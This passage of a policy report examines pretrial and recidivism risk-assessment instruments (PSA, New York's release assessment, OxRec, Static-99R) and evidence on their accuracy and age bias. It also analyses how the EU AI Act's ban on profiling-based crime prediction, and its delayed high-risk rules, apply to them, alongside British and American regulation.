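Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the PSA did not separate defendants well by risk in Dane County, since those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Second, they estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

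The second explanation would be enough to produce the result. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13% of cases from signature bonds to cash bail. If bail prevented misconduct in 5% of the cases moved, misconduct in this group would fall by 0.65 percentage points (0.13 × 0.05). The trial could not have detected such a small change, and even a perfect ranking could have done little to reduce misconduct. The New York simulations predicted larger gains because they compared release with detention, which physically prevents people from missing hearings. Most of the extra bail in Dane County was $500 or less, which many people could presumably pay.

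*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used early data from the trial, also found that the PSA had little overall effect. It found weak signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often cash bail was imposed on people who would have engaged in misconduct without it. Showing the commissioner the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not improve decisions by this measure. Letting the PSA decide alone would have made them worse, as would replacing the commissioner with a large language model. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that algorithms outperform judges, although it comes from a single county and a short checklist.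 It does not contradict the New York results, which involved a more complex model and different judges.

### The same PSA score at 20 and at 50

An instrument that relies on criminal history could treat older people unfairly, because they have had more years to accumulate convictions. In *Justice involvement prediction as individuals age*, Silver, DeMichele and colleagues tested the PSA on 31,527 people aged 18 to 68 who were booked into jail in three American counties in 2017 and 2018 and released before trial. While their cases were open, 21% failed to appear, 23% had a new arrest and 7% had a new arrest for violence.

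The PSA ranked people about equally well at every age, and slightly better among older people:

| Outcome | AUC at the youngest ages | AUC at the oldest ages |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| New arrest | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| New violent arrest | 0.62 | 0.67 |

These figures come from straight lines fitted through the results at each age, and those results are very noisy at the oldest ages. Only 6% of the sample was 56 or over, which is about 145 people at each age. At a rate of 7%, only about ten of those 145 would have a new arrest for violence.

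Silver and colleagues conclude that the PSA is a valid predictor regardless of age. This holds for ranking people of the same age, but older people have a lower risk of a new arrest than younger people with the same score. With the score, type of charge and several other factors held constant, each extra year of age was associated with 1.5% lower odds of a new arrest (an odds ratio of 0.985, which the paper misreports as a fall of 0.15%). An age difference of 30 years corresponds to about 36% lower odds. If a 20-year-old with a certain score has a 30% risk of arrest, an otherwise similar 50-year-old with the same score has a risk of about 21%.

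A court that reads the score as a probability would therefore overestimate the risk of older defendants. The problem may not exist everywhere, since age made no difference in one of the three counties. The data also cover only one period, and the Chicago cohorts showed that a correction for age could go out of date.

### New York City's release assessment

New York City's judges had a release assessment available throughout the years that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. The city's Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit that interviews people after arrest, had used the same assessment since 2003. According to *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020), the agency replaced it in November 2019 to make predictions more accurate by using recent data that reflected changes in the city.

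The replacement took five years and cost $2.7 million, according to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*. The consultancy Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York built it with the agency, using state and city records of arrests and jail stays. Ludwig directs the Crime Lab, so one critic of the judges' predictions also had a part in the new instrument. Luminosity and the Crime Lab set out three aims in *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020): to keep court attendance high, reduce unnecessary detention and reduce disparity.

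The new assessment predicts only whether someone will return to court. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* explains that the factors, points and formulas are public, and that defendants can inspect, challenge and correct their own assessments. This is a clear improvement on COMPAS, whose weights are secret. Defence lawyers can also use this information in their arguments. At one hearing in November 2019, a judge remarked that the defendant had a perfect score and released him without bail. The pandemic interrupted the assessment's use for six months in 2020.

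Two evaluations appeared in 2025. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined how well it works for the agency itself. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compared its recommendations with judges' decisions from 2021 to 2023. Because most people were likely to attend court, the assessment recommended release on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision, for 88% of them. Judges granted it much less often:

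| Charge | Assessment recommended it | Judges granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |

For every 100 people charged with a violent felony, judges declined to follow recommendations to release at least 54 without supervision or bail, which is more than two-thirds of those recommended. This minimum assumes that everyone released this way had a recommendation. Some of the 54 may not have gone to jail, because a judge could also order supervision or set bail that the person could pay.

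The gap is widest for violent charges, which suggests that judges were considering more than court attendance. A forecast of court attendance does not measure the risk of violence. An instrument that predicted violence would address that concern more directly, but as Pollanen's calculations show, most of the people it flagged would not be arrested for a violent offence. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that New York judges give too much weight to the current charge. The recommendation rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

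### Badly built algorithms

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, accept that many criminal justice algorithms have failed, but argue that the cause is often poor construction, not prediction itself. Some builders train a model only on released defendants and ignore the missing outcomes for those who were detained. Others predict one outcome although judges care about several, or design a tool without considering what judges already know and how they will respond to it. Builders can avoid these faults, but the errors of hundreds of individual judges are hard to remove.

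Berk, who blames flawed data more than algorithms for unfairness, similarly writes that there can be no real harm or benefit from a forecast until officials act on it. An agency should therefore correct the step that causes the harm.

The cases in this report give the argument considerable support. A coding error swapped OxRec's formulas, Chicago left expired scores in its system, and New York waited 16 years to update its instrument. A competent agency could have prevented all three failures without giving up prediction.

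But no evidence could refute the argument if its defenders called every failed instrument badly built. Critics can fairly ask why agencies so often build and maintain instruments poorly, and can fairly judge prediction by the instruments that courts actually have. The PSA's developers used far more data than most, yet the instrument ranked people poorly in Dane County. The cause might be its nine simple inputs, which a richer model could improve on, or a limit on how well anyone can predict behaviour over a few months.

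Local testing can at least reveal a poor fit. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) reports one such test, supported by the MacArthur Foundation. A validation study shows whether scores match outcomes in one place, but not whether judges make better decisions when they see the scores. To test Ludwig and Mullainathan's claim, a court would need to repeat the Dane County trial with a model that corrects for missing outcomes, and apply it to a decision that affects whether people go to jail.

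## The EU ban on crime prediction from profiling alone

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime from that person's profile alone. The Act classes most other AI used to predict offending as "high-risk" and sets requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

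*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) contains the most detailed interpretation of the ban. It is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The three conditions

The ban applies only if three conditions hold. The system must assess or predict the risk that a human being will commit a criminal offence. The assessment must rest solely on profiling, on the person's traits and characteristics, or on both. Finally, someone must put the system on the market, put it into service for this purpose, or use it, so the ban binds both the company that sells a tool and the police force that runs it.

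The European Commission interprets "predict" broadly. The term covers crimes that nobody has committed yet as well as attempts and preparations under way, at every stage from police patrols to a prisoner's return to society. Building a profile of typical offenders from other people's records and then applying it to an individual counts as profiling that individual. Nearly all risk assessment instruments work this way, since they estimate a person's risk from the rate in a reference class.

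As in EU data protection law, "profiling" means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability. The Act's examples of traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, address, number of children, debt and type of car. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police predicting rioting or terrorism from facial features.

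### "Solely" and the human assessment

Most disputes will be about the word "solely". The Act exempts a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that the people making the assessment already have objective facts that others can verify and that tie directly to a crime. In one of the European Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have used dark-web chat groups to discuss buying weapons. The Act then allows the police to use software that adds number-plate records to the investigation.

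This exemption applies only if facts already point to a person before the system is used. An officer's approval of a computer's list of names is not enough if only the profile points to those people. The Commission accepts that other elements could also take a system outside the ban, but they must be "real, substantial and meaningful". It cites a 2022 judgment on the screening of air passengers, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice required a person to review every match by non-automated means, using objective criteria, to find false positives.

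The Commission reads "involvement in a criminal activity" broadly enough to cover some forecasts used by courts and prisons. The phrase most naturally describes a crime that has happened or is under way, whereas a parole forecast concerns a possible future crime. But the Commission's examples of permitted systems include one that helps decide on early release and one that helps a judge decide on detention before trial, using criminal history, age group, income and employment. On this reading, COMPAS, RisCanvi and the Public Safety Assessment could all be lawful in the EU, as long as a person weighed the facts of the case and made the decision.

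The Act's list of high-risk systems supports the Commission's interpretation. It includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" from profiling, and tools that assess past criminal behaviour. Those entries would have little purpose if the ban covered most such tools.

The ban does not depend on a model's accuracy. It prohibits a well-calibrated model that uses only age, address and debt, but may allow a badly calibrated one that also uses convictions. This is consistent with the Act's stated aim of judging people on what they have done. However, the ban does not address lawful tools whose base rates are out of date.

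### Places, minor offences and national security

Forecasts of where crime will happen fall outside the ban because they do not normally assess a specific person. But if police add a neighbourhood's risk score to the profile of someone who lives there, the European Commission treats the system as making a prediction about a person.

The ban also exempts predictions about companies and predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A government cannot escape the ban by relabelling a crime as administrative, because the Court of Justice has its own test of what counts as criminal. The ban covers private firms when they work for the police or carry out a legal duty to look for criminals, as banks do with money laundering. It generally does not cover a shop that profiles customers to protect its own business.

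The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has not explained where national security ends and law enforcement begins, which could matter a lot for predictions of terrorism. A company that sells one system for both purposes must still comply with the Act.

### Three invented systems

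Suppose a police force buys a model that scores every adult in a city on their risk of committing burglary, using age, address, debts and type of car. Officers visit the 200 people with the highest scores. The ban applies because the force is using the system to predict crimes by individuals from their characteristics alone. It would still apply if a sergeant checked each name, because the sergeant has no facts linking these people to a burglary.

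Suppose a parole board receives a score based on a prisoner's convictions, age and conduct in custody. The board reads the full file, hears the prisoner and gives its own reasons. This closely matches the Commission's example of early release, so the system would be lawful but high-risk.

A harder case is a police force that scores everyone it has arrested in the past four years, including people who were never charged, and sends officers to warn those most likely to shoot someone. Chicago's list worked in a similar way. The force could argue that an arrest is a verifiable event linked to a criminal activity. But an arrest that led to no charge mainly shows that an officer once suspected someone, perhaps of something minor, and no fact connects the person to a future shooting. The guidelines do not settle the question, but a court has good reason to apply the ban here, because the ban would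 be easy to evade if any past arrest were enough.

The European Commission considers a system likely to be illegal if it rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score, and police then register and monitor those children. The Dutch tool Preselect Recidive is similar in that it also uses the police records of a young person's housemates. It is easier to defend because it covers only young people whom police have questioned as suspects.

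### Duties on permitted systems

A high-risk system must meet requirements that the Act sets out in Articles 8 to 15. These are the ones that bear most directly on risk scores:

- **Data.** Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Developers must take account of the place and setting in which an agency will use the system.
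- **Documentation.** Developers must describe how they built and tested the system, and the system must keep logs of its operation.
- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must understand the system's limits and be able to override it or stop using it.
- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life. Developers must state that level, and the measures behind it, in the instructions.

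OxRec, whose weights were derived from Swedish data, would have had difficulty meeting several of these requirements. In December 2025, the probation service's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still had an empty field for the impact assessment, although data protection law already required one. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) found in its full report on OxRec, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, that the service had assessed the privacy risks of its advisory work as a whole without mentioning the algorithms.

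Human oversight matters most because it can determine whether a system is high-risk or illegal. The inspectorate thought OxRec fit the definition of a banned system "at first sight", but then classed it as high-risk because probation workers made the final estimate and did not rely solely on profiling.

But the same report casts doubt on how independent that estimate was. A training podcast suggested that a worker who judged the risk to be medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the score was a point or two from the medium band and adjust their judgement. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam found that OxRec was the strongest influence on workers' final judgement of the risk of violence. The European Commission expects the people who oversee a system to have the training and authority to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer too readily. A regulator would need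 evidence from real cases to know whether workers resist this bias, such as how often they depart from a score and whether they are right when they do.

### A later start for high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were due to apply to criminal risk tools from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties to 2 December 2027.

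Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Probation services, prisons and police forces could therefore run an existing instrument for more than three and a half years from now without meeting the requirements. The delay also enlarges the group of existing systems, which now includes any that agencies introduce before December 2027.

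This arrangement could discourage agencies from updating their models, even those with the most outdated base rates. If retraining counts as a significant design change, an agency that retrained an old model in 2028 would have to comply at once, while one that left its model alone could wait until 2030. Recalibration seems less likely to count as such a change, but the amending law does not specify whether either does.

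The European Parliament and Council say the delay is needed because technical standards and national bodies to check compliance are lacking. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others. Without those standards, developers have little guidance on what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a risk score.

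Two changes took effect sooner. Agencies now only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, whereas the Act had required them to ensure that this knowledge was sufficient. The Omnibus also lets agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help with a problem like OxRec's neighbourhood score, since an agency cannot easily measure a disparity between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity.

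### When is a formula an AI system?

These rules apply only if the instrument is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions.

The Dutch probation service argued that OxRec was not AI because it did not keep learning during use. Bijlsma and colleagues reject this argument, as the inspectorate did. Under the definition, a system *may* adapt but does not have to, and most machine-learning models in use do not change between updates.

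The meaning of "infers" is harder to settle. Inspectie JenV concluded that OxRec infers, because a computer estimated its weights from past cases using a regression method from the 1970s. It concluded that Static-99R does not, because people devised its scoring rules. The high-risk duties therefore apply to OxRec but not to Static-99R, although both turn a person's history into a risk level that a judge may see.

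Whether people or a computer chose the points is a poor test of whether a scoring system is AI. People chose Static-99R's points using statistical studies of which attributes went with reoffending. The scoring systems that Singh and Castillo tested in Catalonia also add up whole-number points, but a computer chose the points, so they would be AI on the inspectorate's reasoning, even though the same systems would not be if a committee had picked the same points by hand.

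The difference also doesn't reflect how carefully anyone has checked the scores. Static-99R's Dutch validation used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not test calibration, so nobody knows whether a "high" score in the Netherlands corresponds to the intended risk. Probation workers' final judgements matched the result from Static-99R and its companion scales in 82% of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec's.

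Bijlsma and colleagues also find the distinction unconvincing. The Act exempts systems based on rules that only people have defined, but they think this was meant for simple software, such as a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product. They consider two ways of taking OxRec out of the definition as well:

- The Commission exempts very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many attributes, so this exemption probably does not fit.
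- A court could require more than estimating weights. In OxRec, people chose the attributes and how they combine, whereas a neural network can discover for itself that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate group. The trouble is that computer scientists also apply the name "machine learning" to methods as simple as OxRec's.

The Commission has told members of the European Parliament that the Act does not explicitly exclude statistical methods. In a footnote to its guidelines on banned practices, it cites OxRec as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers the authorities. This suggests that the Commission regards OxRec as AI, though a footnote in a non-binding document carries little legal weight.

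A broad definition could bring in ordinary statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals, which legislators probably did not intend, but a narrow one would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act lists this use as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues expect the Court of Justice to decide, and they warn that regulators in 27 countries may reach different answers in the meantime. A law specifically on criminal risk scores could avoid the problem by covering any formula officials use to calculate them, including one they fill in on paper.

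### The case for a full ban

The rights groups Fair Trials, Statewatch and Amnesty argue that safeguards are not enough. They say that police data reproduce discrimination and that treating people as future criminals undermines the presumption of innocence. Amnesty's proposed ban in Britain would cover forecasts about places as well as people.

The AI Act's limits lend some support to its critics. The Act bars predictions based only on inputs that most people find offensive, such as nationality, but it allows arrest records, which can carry the effects of uneven policing into a score. For most criminal risk tools, developers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve a system before an agency uses it. Law enforcement agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

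In *Against Predictive Optimization*, published in 2024, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument, based on whether the tools work. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions based on the prediction. Developers justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her co-authors studied eight of them, including COMPAS, and found that the same seven problems undermined those claims in every case:

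- a good prediction does not show which decision would help
- the recorded outcome differs from what officials care about
- the people being scored differ from those in the training data
- social outcomes may be hard to predict however much data there is
- accuracy can differ between groups
- people have little chance to contest a decision
- people may change their behaviour to suit the measure

They argue that redesign cannot easily remove these problems, and that developers should have to show that a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. Their point about decisions is especially strong, because a court that knows a defendant has a 40% risk of missing a hearing still does not know whether jail, a text message or a bus ticket is the best response.

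Several of the seven problems also affect human judgement, which weakens the argument. A parole board also has to predict the future, it may have learned from cases that no longer resemble the present ones, and a prisoner may find its intuition harder to contest than a published formula. Researchers who defend prediction, such as Berk, Ludwig and Mullainathan, reply that banning scores would leave these judgements in place and make their errors harder to see. The New York bail data support their view, but in the Dane County trial, showing the score did not improve decisions.

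Police and governments also stress scarce resources and public safety. Stephen Kavanagh, a former executive director at INTERPOL, wants police to treat data and computing power as "strategic assets", according to *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI. In answers to the Dutch lower house, the state secretary for justice called risk assessment an important means of protecting society, provided the probation service does it responsibly.

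Much of the disagreement is about what would replace a score. Researchers could test this by comparing the Dutch probation service's advice before it paused its use of OxRec with its advice during the pause, and later comparing reoffending between the two periods. A randomized trial would be better, because other things will also have changed, but the pause offers evidence that neither side has had.

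The case for a ban is strongest where a high score leads to punishment or surveillance and nobody has shown that using the score improves decisions. It is weaker where scores are used to decide who is offered help, as in READI Chicago. The EU ban does not distinguish between these uses. A youth service that predicted which children would commit crimes from their family circumstances alone, then offered them a mentor, would seem to meet the same three conditions as a police force that put them under surveillance.

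### Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent ban. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's limits on fully automated decisions but kept a right to human intervention. In 2026 the government announced a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI, with a budget of £125 million. RUSI reports that several forces already use predictive analytics, for example to manage the risk of domestic abuse, and that a central body could spread successful tools nationally.

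The commentary also identifies a conflict in the government's plans. Ministers want AI to free officers from paperwork, but predictive models depend on the records that officers write. If officers record fewer details, some kinds of crime could appear to fall in a model's data when only reporting has fallen.

American rules vary by state and city. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became one of the first US cities to ban predictive policing. Its council can approve an exception if it finds that the technology is scientifically valid and will not perpetuate bias. Unlike the EU ban, the Santa Cruz ban covers forecasts of where crime will happen, which the city's police had used.

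A 2019 California state law, Senate Bill 36, requires agencies that use pretrial risk scores to validate their tool at least once every three years. They must test how accurately and reliably it predicts missed hearings and new offences, and check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The law applies whether or not the tool counts as AI, so it avoids the dispute over OxRec and Static-99R.

### Enforcement and checks on base rates

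No authority appears to have publicly enforced the EU ban against a crime prediction system in the 22 months since it took effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Some countries were also slow to appoint regulators. In July 2026, Bijlsma and colleagues wrote that the Dutch law that would give the job to the data protection authority was still a proposal. The closest thing to a test of the ban so far is the OxRec report, in which the inspectorate concluded that the ban did not apply.

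The AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to check that base rates still hold. Its data rules should stop an agency from applying weights fitted to Swedish data to Dutch suspects without good evidence, and its accuracy rules should catch some drift. Developers must also monitor their systems after release, but this duty excludes law enforcement agencies' sensitive operational data, which might include the outcomes needed to check the predictions. A developer could also report a stable AUC and call the system accurate, even if its predictions had drifted as far as those of the Chicago models.

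California's three-year rule comes closer because it requires fresh local outcomes. Its value depends on how quickly rates change. If a base rate halved steadily over 12 years, a model would overpredict by about 19% after three years and 78% after ten. A change of that size is within the range of differences between the Chicago cohorts. Checking every three years would prevent most of the error if the agency compared predicted with observed rates, rather than only testing how well the model ranks people by risk.

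The First Step Act of 2018 sets the strictest timetable. It requires the US Attorney General to review and validate federal prisons' risk assessment system every year, and to compare reoffending among prisoners with the same classification to look for unwarranted disparities. Neither American law limits how far predicted and observed rates may differ before an agency must recalibrate the tool or stop using it.
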